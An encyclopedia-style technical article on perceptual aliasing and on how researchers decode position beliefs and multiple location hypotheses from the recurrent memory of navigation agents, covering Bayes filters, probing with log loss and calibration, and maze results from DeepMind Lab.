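# Decoding position uncertainty and multiple location hypotheses from the memory of navigation agents

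## Perceptual aliasing and the belief over positions

Perceptual aliasing occurs when two or more different places give an agent the same observation. A person who wakes in one of two identical hotel corridors cannot tell which one they are in until they see something that differs, such as a window at the far end or a stairwell after the third door. Navigation agents, the robots and computer programs that learn to move through a maze or a building toward a goal, face the same problem. When this happens, an agent's memory might hold both possible positions with a sensible probability for each, a single guess, or no information about which place it is in. To find out, researchers train a decoder, a separate model that predicts a fact about the world, such as the agent's position, from the agent's memory.

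### Places that look the same

The term "perceptual aliasing" comes from early work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Whitehead and Ballard introduced it in *Active Perception and Reinforcement Learning*, and their article *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (1991) analyses the problems it causes. Their agent moved coloured blocks and registered only a few of them at a time, as a string of 20 bits. Different arrangements of blocks could produce the same string, and one arrangement could produce several strings, depending on which blocks the agent attended to. The original definition covers both cases, but work on navigation mostly concerns the first.

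The harm from perceptual aliasing is easiest to see in a row of eight states with a reward at the right-hand end, where moving right is always best. If the third and sixth states look alike, the agent learns a single estimate of future reward for both, which is too high for the third and too low for the sixth. In the fourth state, the agent then expects more reward from going back than from going on, so it turns round. Whitehead and Ballard found that such a learner moves away from the best policy even when it starts with it, and never settles on one policy.

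Some later definitions, such as the one in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, also require the look-alike situations to call for different responses. For example, a robot that sees only forward should back up if there is a battery charger behind it. Siddique, Browne and Grimshaw (2023) give a maze example in *Lateralization in Agents' Decision Making*, where two cells have the same pattern of open and blocked neighbours, but the agent must go right from one and left from the other. The condition matters for memory because an agent gains little by telling two places apart if the same move suits both.

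### Partial observability and the Bayes filter

An environment is partially observable when a single observation does not determine the state of the world. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot in an office building. The robot is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance that it is on the fifth. If it reacts only to its latest observation, it must act the same way in every place that looks the same. To do better, it needs its history, meaning all its observations and actions so far in the episode.

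A position belief condenses the agent's history, which grows with every step, into a probability for each place where the agent might be. The correct belief is what Bayes' rule gives for the full history and the true rules of the environment. It is multimodal when it has two or more separate peaks, as it does for the robot in the office building. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the correct belief over the full state of the world is a sufficient statistic, which means that an agent that has it would learn nothing more about the present state by going back over the history.

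The Bayes filter keeps the belief up to date in two steps. It shifts the belief according to the action, then reweights it by the new observation:

$$\bar b_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{O(o_{t+1} \mid s')\, \bar b_{t+1}(s')}{\sum_{x} O(o_{t+1} \mid x)\, \bar b_{t+1}(x)}$$

Here $b_t(s)$ is the probability that the agent is at place $s$ at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action it takes there. $T(s' \mid s, a_t)$ is the probability that this action carries it from $s$ to $s'$. The term $\bar b_{t+1}$ is the belief after the move and before the next observation. $O(o_{t+1} \mid s')$ is the probability of observing $o_{t+1}$ at $s'$. The sum in the denominator runs over all places $x$ and makes the new probabilities add up to one.

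For example, suppose an agent moves along a line of five cells with doors at cells 1, 2 and 4. It knows this map, senses doors without error and moves exactly one cell at a time, but does not know where it starts. The last column gives the entropy of the belief, which measures how spread out the belief is. Entropy is zero when one cell has all the probability, and $\log_2 n$ bits when $n$ cells are equally likely.

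| Moment | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 2.32 bits |
| Sees a door | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.58 bits |
| Moves right | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1.58 bits |
| Sees a door | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

The agent saw the same thing both times. Without memory, it would assign probability one third to each of cells 1, 2 and 4 after seeing the second door. It could identify cell 2 because its earlier belief, shifted by the move, had peaks at cells 2, 3 and 5, and only cell 2 of these has a door. If it had seen no door after moving, cells 3 and 5 would each have had probability one half.

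Storing a single guess does not work here. An agent that settled on cell 4 after the first door would expect to arrive at cell 5, which has no door. The agent then sees a door, which rules out its guess, but it has already discarded the alternatives.

Because real motion and sensing are noisy, the probability of each candidate position matters as well as the list of candidates. In a four-cell example from Kaelbling and colleagues, each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. Cell 3 is the goal and the only cell that looks different, and the agent starts with probability one third on each of the other cells. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the belief is 0.10 on cell 1 and 0.45 each on cells 2 and 4. After a second move east with the same result, the belief is 0.10 on cell 1, 0.164 on cell 2 and 0.736 on cell 4. The three candidates are the same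 after both moves, so a memory that stored only which cells were still possible would contain none of what the agent learned from the second move.

Robots used this filter long before anyone looked for it in a neural network. Fox, Burgard and Thrun (2011), in *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments*, explain it with a hallway of look-alike doors and describe two museum tour-guide robots that used it. The robots stored the belief on a fine grid, typically with cells 10 to 40 centimetres wide. The common alternative, a Kalman filter, describes the robot's position by a single bell curve. This is accurate for tracking a robot from a known start, but the curve has only one peak, so it cannot represent the belief that the robot is at one of two doors. The derivation of Markov localization also assumes that the robot's location is the only thing in the world that affects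 its sensors. Crowds of visitors violate this assumption, so Fox and colleagues had to discard readings that people had probably caused.

The two steps can also happen separately. The agent in *Acting from Belief, Looking When Needed* (2026) shares its sensor with another task. While the other task is using the sensor, the agent keeps updating its belief from its actions, then corrects that belief with the next observation it gets.

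### Position, layout and objects

In the five-cell example the agent had a map, because computing $O(o \mid s)$ requires knowing which cells have doors. Most learning agents enter buildings they have never seen, so up to three things are unknown: the agent's position, the layout, and the locations of objects. One can combine all three into a single state and define one belief over it, but a memory may handle one of them well and another badly.

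An agent that knows its exact position may still not know the building's layout or where objects are. In the standard PointNav task, described in *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), the agent must reach coordinates such as 5 metres north and 3 metres west of its start. A GPS+Compass sensor tracks its position and heading relative to that start, but it has no map, so it doesn't know in advance where the walls are. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, also removed vision. Their agent receives its exact position, its heading and the goal, and must infer where the walls are from moves that fail. In ObjectNav, the location of the goal is unknown too. As Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) define the task in *ObjectNav Revisited*, the agent starts at a random spot in an unexplored building and must find an object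 such as a chair. It may have a localization sensor, but this doesn't show where the chairs are. A later version of PointNav removed the GPS+Compass sensor and added noise to movement and sensing, which made the agent's position uncertain as well.

Uncertainty about layout is easy to confuse with uncertainty about position. *Generative-Model Predictive Planning for Navigation in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) presents its method as robust to perceptual aliasing, and its agent carries several hypotheses at once, but these are about the layout of unseen corridors. Likewise, a decoded map can give a cell a 50 percent chance of being blocked even when the agent has no uncertainty about its position.

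Some designs start by separating the unknowns. The agent in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) searches a 6 by 6 room for objects. It cannot work out where the room is relative to itself until it has seen two adjacent walls, and until then it keeps no candidate cells for unseen objects. After that, it keeps a separate belief for each target, spread evenly over the cells where the target could still be. *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (Guo, Azar and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar separation at the decoding stage, using different decoders for the agent's current position, its past positions and the positions of objects.

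### Recurrent memory

Exact beliefs are usually too expensive to compute, and they require the true rules of the environment, which a learning agent does not have. Deep reinforcement learning instead lets the agent learn its own summary of the history, as *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. In most of the agents discussed here, that summary sits in a recurrent neural network. At each step the network takes its previous internal state, a list of numbers, together with the latest input, and computes a new list of the same length:

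$$h_t = u(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The list $h_t$ is the agent's memory, which holds what the agent has learned about the current building since the episode began. The function $u$ contains the network's weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed. They hold what the agent has learned about buildings in general.

The two common designs are the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). Both use gates, learned values between zero and one that set how much of each old number to keep and how much to overwrite, which helps information survive over many steps. An LSTM carries two lists of numbers, a hidden state and a cell state, while a GRU carries one, and neither design reserves any of these numbers for position.

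A memory might still come to hold a belief without being trained to, because the belief is updated one step at a time, as the memory is, and contains everything about the history that matters for predicting reward. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) tested this by training several types of recurrent network to predict future reward. It then estimated the mutual information between the memory and the correct belief, which is roughly the number of bits of information that one contains about the other. In one task, the agent climbs a mountain while sensing only a noisy altitude, and does not know which of four directions it faces. Its reward rose sharply as the mutual information went from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

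*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result in a task without navigation, where a GRU predicted rewards that sometimes did not arrive. After training, a linear readout of the GRU's memory explained 67 percent of the variance in the correct beliefs, compared with 41 percent before training.

Mutual information can be high even when the memory encodes no uncertainty. Lambrechts and colleagues also used a T-shaped maze with exact movement, where a signal at the start indicates which way to turn at the end. An agent that remembers the signal and counts its steps is never uncertain, so the correct belief always has a single peak. The best networks still reached about 6.5 bits of mutual information out of a possible 6.67.

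The memory is also likely to have gaps. When Lambrechts and colleagues added variables irrelevant to reward, the memory held less information about them as training went on. El Asri and Trischler (2019), in *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs*, found networks that merged states even though their observations differed. Their tiny maze has two dead ends where the same action is best. In 50 training runs without extra exploration, the LSTM failed to learn the best policy 14 times and the GRU 10 times. In a failed run they examined, the memories for the two dead ends became practically the same. When the rewards made a different action best at each dead end, the LSTM never failed and the GRU failed 4 times. So an agent may confuse two corridors because they look the same, or because its training gave it no reason to distinguish them.

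### Decoders

An agent's memory is a list $h$ of a few hundred unlabelled numbers, so researchers train a separate model, called a decoder or probe, to predict the agent's position from it. They let a trained agent move around, record its memory and true position at each step, and use these pairs for supervised learning. Alain and Bengio (2016) set out the method for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Their linear probe multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$, adds a vector $c$, and turns the result into probabilities, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + c)$. With one output per grid cell, these probabilities form a distribution over places, called the decoded belief. Other studies use a small neural network instead of the single matrix.

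Training the decoder must not change the agent's memory, which should reflect only the agent's own training. Neural networks learn from gradients, which give the direction to change each weight to reduce an error. If the decoder's gradients reached the agent, the agent would learn to store its position in order to reduce the decoder's error. Alain and Bengio therefore block the decoder's gradients from reaching the network being decoded, as do Guo and colleagues.

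The decoder is usually trained on the agent's true position, not on the correct belief. It learns to output probabilities because it is scored with log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true place, which heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. The best possible decoder gives each place a probability equal to how often the agent was there when its memory looked the same. If the agent is equally often in two identical corridors and its memory is the same in both, a good decoder will assign each a probability of one half. Further tests are needed to tell whether the agent itself represents both possibilities or the split exists only in the decoder's output.

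## How to tell several stored hypotheses from missing information

Two peaks in a decoded belief show only that the agent's memory does not fully separate two places. The peaks appear whether the memory holds weighted hypotheses, a single guess that may be wrong, or no information about which place is correct.

### Two corridors and a lamp

Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in corridor A or corridor B, which look the same except for a flickering lamp. The agent looks twice, and each time it sees the lamp lit with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. By Bayes' rule, seeing the lamp lit multiplies the odds of A by four, and seeing it unlit divides them by four. The correct belief in A is 0.94 after seeing it lit twice, 0.50 after seeing it lit once, and 0.06 after seeing it unlit both times.

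The table compares three possible memories by the probability of A that an ideal decoder would output for each. The count memory stores the number of sightings. The guess memory stores only the name of the more likely corridor, with ties decided by the first look. The empty memory stores nothing about the lamp.

| What the agent saw | Share of episodes | Count memory | Guess memory | Empty memory |
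|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, lamp | 34% | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Lamp, no lamp | 16% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| No lamp, lamp | 16% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| No lamp, no lamp | 34% | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Log loss | | 0.54 bits | 0.72 bits | 1 bit |
| Likelier corridor is the true one | | 80% | 80% | 50% |

All three decoders put some probability on both corridors in every episode. With the guess memory, the 0.2 on the other corridor is the rate at which the guess is wrong. The decoder learned that rate from thousands of episodes, and the agent's memory does not store it. The guess memory is the same whether the two looks agreed or cancelled out.

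Log loss distinguishes the count memory from the guess memory, but accuracy doesn't, because both give the right corridor 80 percent of the time.

The relative sizes of the two peaks can also be misleading. If the agent spent four times as many episodes in A as in B, the decoder for an empty memory would output the base rate, 0.8 for A, every time. Unequal peaks are evidence about the memory only if they differ from what a decoder would output without it.

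### Excess log loss

The gap between 0.72 and 0.54 bits has a general meaning. Write $S$ for the agent's true place, $\eta$ for its history and $h$ for its memory. The log loss of a decoder $q$ splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}\log_2 q(S\mid h) = \mathrm{H}(S\mid h) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid h)\big)\right]$$

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) derive this split for decoders of language models in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. The first part, the conditional entropy $\mathrm{H}(S\mid h)$, is the uncertainty about the place that remains once the memory is known. The second part is the decoder's error, measured with the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$. This is the average number of bits that predicting $q$ adds to the log loss when the right distribution is $p$, and it is zero only if the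 two are the same. An ideal decoder outputs $p(\cdot\mid h)$ exactly, so its log loss is $\mathrm{H}(S\mid h)$.

Someone who had the agent's full history and applied Bayes' rule would have a log loss of $\mathrm{H}(S\mid\eta)$, the average entropy of the correct belief. The agent computes its memory from its history, so the memory would tell this person nothing new, and $\mathrm{H}(S\mid\eta)=\mathrm{H}(S\mid\eta,h)$. The excess log loss of an ideal decoder is then

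$$\mathrm{H}(S\mid h)-\mathrm{H}(S\mid\eta) = \mathrm{H}(S\mid h)-\mathrm{H}(S\mid\eta,h) = I(S;\eta\mid h).$$

The right-hand side is the information about position that the history holds and the memory lacks. It also equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the correct belief and the decoded one:

$$I(S;\eta\mid h)=\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid\eta)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid h)\big)\right]$$

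For the guess memory, this divergence is 0.12 bits when the two looks agree and 0.32 bits when they disagree. The average, weighted by how often each case happens, is 0.18 bits, the gap between 0.72 and 0.54. The empty memory lacks 0.46 bits.

This measure only works where the history contains evidence favoring one hypothesis over another. While an agent is inside one of two identical hallways, as in an experiment by Guo and colleagues, the correct belief assigns each hallway a probability of one half, so a memory that stores nothing about which hallway the agent is in has no excess log loss.

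The measured excess also includes the decoder's own error, since real decoders are imperfect. A small excess is good evidence that the memory is missing little information, but a large one may only mean that the decoder was too weak or had too little training data.

Researchers disagree about how powerful a decoder should be. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing one, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of the information. But they also prove that if a language model gives every sentence a different internal representation, those representations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves. By the same reasoning, a memory that stored the agent's entire history in scrambled form would have no excess log loss, even if the agent had inferred nothing from it, because the decoder would do all the inference.

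*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with an opponent's plans but is useless to anyone who cannot break the code. The paper proposes measuring information relative to a limited set of decoders. With no limit on the decoders, this measure equals ordinary mutual information.

Even a limited decoder can recover a belief that the agent never computed. In the lamp example, each look shifts the logarithm of the odds by the same amount, up or down, so a linear decoder could recover the correct belief from a plain recording of the two looks, even if the agent had never combined them. A network with random weights may also keep traces of recent inputs, so researchers run the same decoding on untrained networks for comparison.

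### Calibrated but incorrect

A decoder is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the agent is in each location. For example, the agent should be in corridor A on 80 percent of the steps where the decoder gives A a probability of 0.8. All three decoders in the lamp example are calibrated, including the one that always outputs 0.5.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) explain in *Beyond calibration* why calibration is not enough. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives each person in a group a 60 percent risk of cancer, and 60 percent of them have it. The group could still consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which 20 percent do, so the classifier would be wrong about every individual's risk. The guess memory has the same problem. Its decoded 0.8 is an average over episodes where the correct belief is 0.94 and episodes where it is 0.50, so it is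 not the correct belief in any of them.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a decomposition of the log loss into three parts:

$$\text{log loss} = \text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

The calibration loss comes from predicted probabilities that don't match observed frequencies. The grouping loss comes from giving the same probabilities to cases whose correct probabilities differ. The irreducible loss would remain even with the correct belief. An ideal decoder has no calibration loss, so the excess derived above is all grouping loss.

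Measuring the grouping loss directly requires the correct belief, which is usually unknown. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show how to get a lower bound without it. They take cases with the same predicted probability, group them by some other feature, and check whether the true frequencies differ between groups. For a navigation agent, the feature could come from its history. If one sorts the episodes with a decoded probability of 0.8 for A by whether the second look also showed the lamp, the agent is in A in 94 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other. A researcher could therefore detect the missing information without computing the Bayes filter.

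In practice, too, a model can guess a hidden state better than chance without holding the right belief about it. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) studied a language model reading text governed by a hidden variable with eight possible states, and fitted a linear map from the model's internal state to the belief of an optimal observer. The decoded belief explained 49 percent of the variance in the optimal observer's belief. Its most probable state was the true state 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for the optimal observer. A control model also guessed the state above chance, but its internal state explained little of the variance in the optimal observer's belief.

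A fall in decoded entropy during an episode is also weaker evidence of stored uncertainty than it seems. An agent that stores only one guess will often guess more accurately as it sees more. If the decoder can tell from the memory how far the episode has progressed, it will output sharper distributions as the episode goes on, even though the agent never stored any uncertainty.

### Decoders that output one position

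Some decoders output a single pair of coordinates instead of a probability for each place. Researchers usually train them to minimise the squared distance to the true position, so the best answer is the average of the possible positions.

If an agent is equally likely to be in either of two parallel hallways whose centre lines are 4 metres apart, the decoder's best single estimate is the midpoint, inside the wall between them. This estimate is wrong by 2 metres every time. The memory could still hold the exact distance along the hallway and two equally weighted hypotheses about which hallway the agent is in, but a researcher who saw only the error might conclude that the memory holds an imprecise estimate of position.

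If the decoder is trained to minimise plain distance instead of squared distance, its best answer is in whichever hallway is likelier. The output then looks like a confident guess and gives no sign of the second hypothesis.

Guo and colleagues avoided both problems by dividing positions into cells and decoding a probability for each. They point out a similar limit in networks that learn by predicting the next camera image as a single frame, which can represent only the average of the possible images. The contrastive methods they also tested can represent a distribution over those images.

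### Tests that separate the cases

The most direct test is to vary the strength of the evidence and check whether the decoded weights change with it. In the lamp example, the decoded probability of A should take three values (0.94, 0.50 and 0.06) if the memory stores weighted hypotheses, while a guess memory can produce only two. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) applies this idea more widely by looking inside a language model for the set of all beliefs that an optimal observer could reach.

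Researchers have to compare the decoded belief with the correct belief separately for each episode. After one sighting in two looks, the belief decoded from the guess memory is 0.8 in half of the episodes and 0.2 in the other half. These average to the correct value of 0.5, so a graph of average decoded belief against average correct belief would not show the error.

Another test gives the agent a cue early on, followed by a long stretch where everything looks the same. If the decoder can still use the cue at the end, the information must have come from memory, because the current observation doesn't contain it. The T-shaped maze of Lambrechts and colleagues is a test of this kind, with a corridor of 50 or 100 cells. The LSTM had trouble reaching a high reward at 50 cells, and the GRU also had trouble at 100. Their cue was perfectly reliable, so a network could pass by storing a single fact.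 A test for weighted hypotheses would need an unreliable cue, like the lamp.

A weak late cue is a better test of whether the agent kept the alternatives than a decisive one. If the agent sees a sign that exists only in corridor A, its decoded position should jump to the matching point in A, which requires it to have kept track of how far it had walked. But an agent with a firm guess of B could make the same jump, because the sign alone identifies the corridor. For a weak cue, suppose the agent takes a third look and doesn't see the lamp. If it saw the lamp on both earlier looks, the correct belief in A falls from 0.94 to 0.80. If it saw the lamp only on the first look, the belief falls from 0.50 to 0.20. The guess memory is the same in both cases, so the best updated belief it allows is 0.50 in both. Because of the early loss of 0.18 bits, an agent with this memory can no longer tell which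 corridor is more likely.

These tests show what information the memory contains, but a plain record of past observations could pass them too. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) used a stricter comparison. They trained one small network to map the agent's memory to the correct belief and another to map the correct belief back to the memory. They then measured the errors in both directions, and how much reward changed when they replaced the original states with the mapped ones. A record of the two lamp observations would fail the second mapping. A belief of 0.50 can come from lamp then no lamp, or from no lamp then lamp, so the record cannot be recovered from the belief.

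Kuo and colleagues ran this comparison on small tasks where the correct beliefs can be computed. In one, the agent controls a cart and must infer from noisy rewards which end of a track is the goal. They compared agents trained only on reward with agents whose recurrent network also learned to predict future observations and rewards. The memories of the predictive agents matched the correct beliefs more closely, even on tasks where both kinds of agent acted optimally.

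Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a good belief. If an agent only has to choose a corridor after two looks, it earns as much reward with the guess memory as with the count memory. The difference matters once the agent can take a third look for a small reward penalty. With the count memory, it can save the third look for cases where the first two disagreed, but with the guess memory it cannot tell when a third look is worth taking.

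The opposite inference can fail too. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) found that errors in a language model's decoded beliefs did not predict how far its choices departed from the Bayesian ones. The paper notes that this doesn't prove the beliefs were irrelevant. A model may spread its choices because its belief is wrong, or because it correctly rates the options as about equally good.

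Researchers can test whether the agent uses the stored belief by editing the memory and checking whether the agent's actions change. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reviews work that distinguishes whether a fact can be decoded, whether the decoding result reflects the memory rather than the decoder's own capacity, and whether the fact affects behaviour. One method it describes is to remove a property from the internal state and check whether behaviour changes. In the lamp example, researchers could change the stored weights from 0.94 and 0.06 to 0.50 each. An agent that uses these weights should then take another look if looking takes little effort.

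Few results so far pass both prediction and intervention tests. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched pretrained language models for groups of internal features that together encode a weighted mixture of states. Features can appear to form such a mixture when each one only responds to a different range of a shared variable. Prediction and intervention both supported the belief interpretation in only one group. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that editing a grid-world agent's internal activations gave only limited control over its moves, although the decoders could read much of the relevant information. A failed edit is hard to interpret because the agent may use another copy of the same information.

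### The Mountain Hike experiments

Most studies of navigation agents never compute the correct belief, so they cannot show how much of it the memory lacks. Lambrechts and colleagues approximated this belief in two versions of their Mountain Hike task. The agent walks across a square map, 2 units on each side, from one corner region to a summit near the opposite corner. Each step is 0.1 units long, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the agent's altitude sensor has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reward at each step is the agent's altitude relative to the summit, which is always negative, so the agent does best by reaching the summit quickly while staying on the ridges.

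In the standard Mountain Hike the agent always faces north, but in the Varying Mountain Hike its heading is unknown. Its actions are relative to that heading, so after a few steps forward it could be in any of four directions from the known starting point. The belief then has several peaks until the altitude readings rule some of them out.

Positions on the map are continuous, so Lambrechts and colleagues could not list a probability for each one. They used a particle filter, which represents the belief as a cloud of simulated agents called particles. At each step, every particle makes the agent's move with its own random noise. The filter then gives more weight to particles whose altitude fits the sensor reading and draws the next cloud according to those weights. The cloud can split into clusters, so it can represent a belief with several peaks.

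They then estimated the mutual information between the memory $h$ and the belief $b$ with a separate network $T$, which assigns a score to each pair of a memory and a particle cloud. Some pairs came from the same moment and others were shuffled. For any such network,

$$I(h;b)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\left[T(h,b)\right]-\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{T(h,b)}\right].$$

Training $T$ to maximize the right-hand side gives an estimate of the mutual information. If memory and belief were independent, matched and shuffled pairs would have the same distribution and the estimate would be close to zero.

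This measure compares the memory with the belief, not with the agent's true position, so a memory that loses the weights scores lower. In the lamp example, the count memory shares 1.58 bits with the correct belief, the guess memory 0.68 bits and the empty memory none.

Lambrechts and colleagues trained five types of recurrent network, four times each, and recorded the mutual information and the return (total discounted reward) throughout training. The two rose together, with a linear correlation across all networks of 0.59 in the standard version and 0.60 in the varying one. The rank correlation, which considers only the order of the values, was 0.30 and 0.62. In the standard version, the best policies had clearly higher mutual information on average than the rest. For the GRU, mutual information also rose during training when it was measured with the agent moving completely at random, although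 it was lower than on the agent's usual routes. This means the GRU's memory also carried information about the belief away from familiar paths.

The correlation does not show that a better belief caused the higher return, because it pools networks from early and late in training, and training improves many things at once. Nobody knows the maximum mutual information in the Mountain Hike, so nobody can say how much information is missing at 4.5 bits. In the lamp example, the maximum is 1.58 bits, so 0.68 bits is clearly incomplete. The amount of mutual information also does not show which features of the belief the memory holds. It could be high even if the memory stored the centre of the particle cloud but not how the cloud splits into clusters.

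### A belief that needs no decoder

Some agents store their belief explicitly. *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021) describes one example, the clone-structured graph, in which each observation has several hidden states called clones. All the clones of a white tile produce the observation "white", but they differ in which states come before and after them. The model learns these connections from a long sequence of moves and observations. It then runs a Bayes filter over the clones, so each clone's probability can be read directly.

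George and colleagues showed that the method can recover the layout of a room with 48 locations and only four colours from a random walk of 50,000 steps. In another test, with two identical patches of floor, the clones for both patches were active while the agent stayed inside one of them. The ambiguity disappeared as soon as the agent stepped outside. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) used such a graph in an environment with 105 locations and six tile colours.

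An explicit belief can still be wrong about the world because it depends on the learned graph. In a 9 by 11 room with a uniform interior, George and colleagues' model could not distinguish a few locations in the middle. De Tinguy, Verbelen and Dhoedt (2024) also object in *Learning dynamic cognitive map with autonomous navigation* that these models often need long training and a map size fixed in advance.

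In *Integrating cognitive map learning and active inference for planning in ambiguous environments*, Van de Maele, Dhoedt and colleagues (2023) tested how agents use such a belief. Their maze has many red and white tiles and a single green tile, the goal, at the centre. The agent sees only the tile it stands on. It starts on a random white tile with its belief spread evenly over all states. One agent planned greedily towards the goal from its current belief. The other used active inference, which here means also valuing moves expected to reduce its uncertainty. Over 400 trials, the greedy agent reached the goal 98.5 percent of the time, taking an average of 10.92 steps when it succeeded. The active inference agent always reached the goal, taking an average of 7.92 steps.

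The gap was much larger in a T-shaped maze where a coloured cue behind the agent showed which door hid the reward, and choosing a door ended the episode. The active inference agent turned round to look at the cue and chose the correct door every time. The greedy agent usually walked on without looking and chose correctly in 56.75 percent of trials, although it planned from the same kind of explicit belief.

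## Maze agents trained by reward in DeepMind Lab

The designers of the maze planners in the previous section built in an explicit belief. A network trained to collect reward has no such component, so researchers have to decode its memory to learn whether it tracks its position. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) did this early on for agents in first-person 3D mazes that run on the game engine now called DeepMind Lab.

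### Mazes, respawns and agents

The agent sees a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels and chooses among eight movements. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, and pieces of fruit along the way earn 1 or 2. Once the agent reaches the goal, the game respawns it at a new random position and heading in the same maze, and it has to find the goal again, as often as it can before time runs out. The agent still needs its memory after a respawn, because the goal has not moved, but it can no longer infer its position from where it was before and has to work it out from the next few images.

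There are five mazes. Two are small (5 by 10 cells) and two are large (9 by 15). In one maze of each size, the goal is always in the same place (Static 1 and Static 2), while in the other it moves at the start of every episode (Random Goal 1 and Random Goal 2). The fifth is the I-maze, described below.

Each agent is trained and tested in the same maze, so its weights can store the layout. Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, trained a simplified version of the most elaborate agent on 1,000 mazes and tested it on 100 new ones. In the new mazes, it returned to the goal no faster than it had first found it. On a simple square loop with two routes to the goal, it took the shorter one 50.4 percent of the time. The decoding results below therefore concern agents locating themselves in a familiar maze, and provide little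 evidence about whether such a memory could map a new one.

All the agents learn by an actor-critic method, in which one network outputs both the probabilities of the next action and an estimate of future reward. They differ in memory, inputs and training signals:

- The feed-forward agent has no memory and acts on the current image alone.
- The plain LSTM agent adds one LSTM with 256 units.
- The stacked agents have two LSTMs, one feeding the other. They also receive their own velocity, their previous action and their previous reward.
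- Most of the stacked agents have extra training targets. Some predict a coarse depth map of the view, either from the image features or from the second LSTM. Some predict loop closure, meaning whether the agent has returned to a place it visited earlier in the episode.

The depth target has 4 by 16 pixels, each in one of eight distance bands. Mirowski and colleagues preferred bands to a single number because squared error allows only one peak per pixel. Decoders that output a single position have the same limitation. Agents trained to predict banded depth also earned more reward.

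The position decoder is linear, with one output for each location (50 in the small mazes, 135 in the large ones and 77 in the I-maze). Its input is the hidden units of the last LSTM or, for the feed-forward agent, the last layer of image features. Its gradients do not reach the agent.

### Entropy after a respawn

Mirowski and colleagues observed that the entropy of the decoded belief spikes after a respawn and then falls as the agent sees more of the maze. The example in their paper shows a depth-predicting agent at four moments of one episode in Random Goal 1. The decoded probability is initially spread over several parts of the maze and ends almost entirely on the true cell. Videos show the same decoder in other mazes.

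This is how a Bayes filter would behave, but the paper shows it only in examples. It gives no average entropy curve and no comparison with a correct belief, so readers cannot tell whether the entropy falls as fast as it should given the images, or whether the early peaks have the right weights. A memory that held only a single guess could produce the same curve if it also held some information about how recently the agent had respawned.

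The simulator can render the view from any position, so one could have run a particle filter on the known maze, as Lambrechts and colleagues did on their mountain task, and compared its belief with the decoded one at each step.

### Accuracy with and without memory

The table gives the percentage of steps on which the decoder's most probable cell was the true one. Each figure comes from 100 test episodes of the single agent with the highest reward.

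| Maze | Cells | Feed-forward | Plain LSTM | Stacked, depth from second LSTM | Stacked, both depth targets and loop closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static 1 (small) | 50 | 64.3 | 88.6 | 95.4 | 94.5 |
| Static 2 (large) | 135 | 55.6 | 80.4 | 94.0 | 92.6 |
| Random Goal 1 (small) | 50 | 51.8 | 51.1 | 85.5 | 83.7 |
| Random Goal 2 (large) | 135 | 30.0 | 33.4 | 72.4 | 81.5 |

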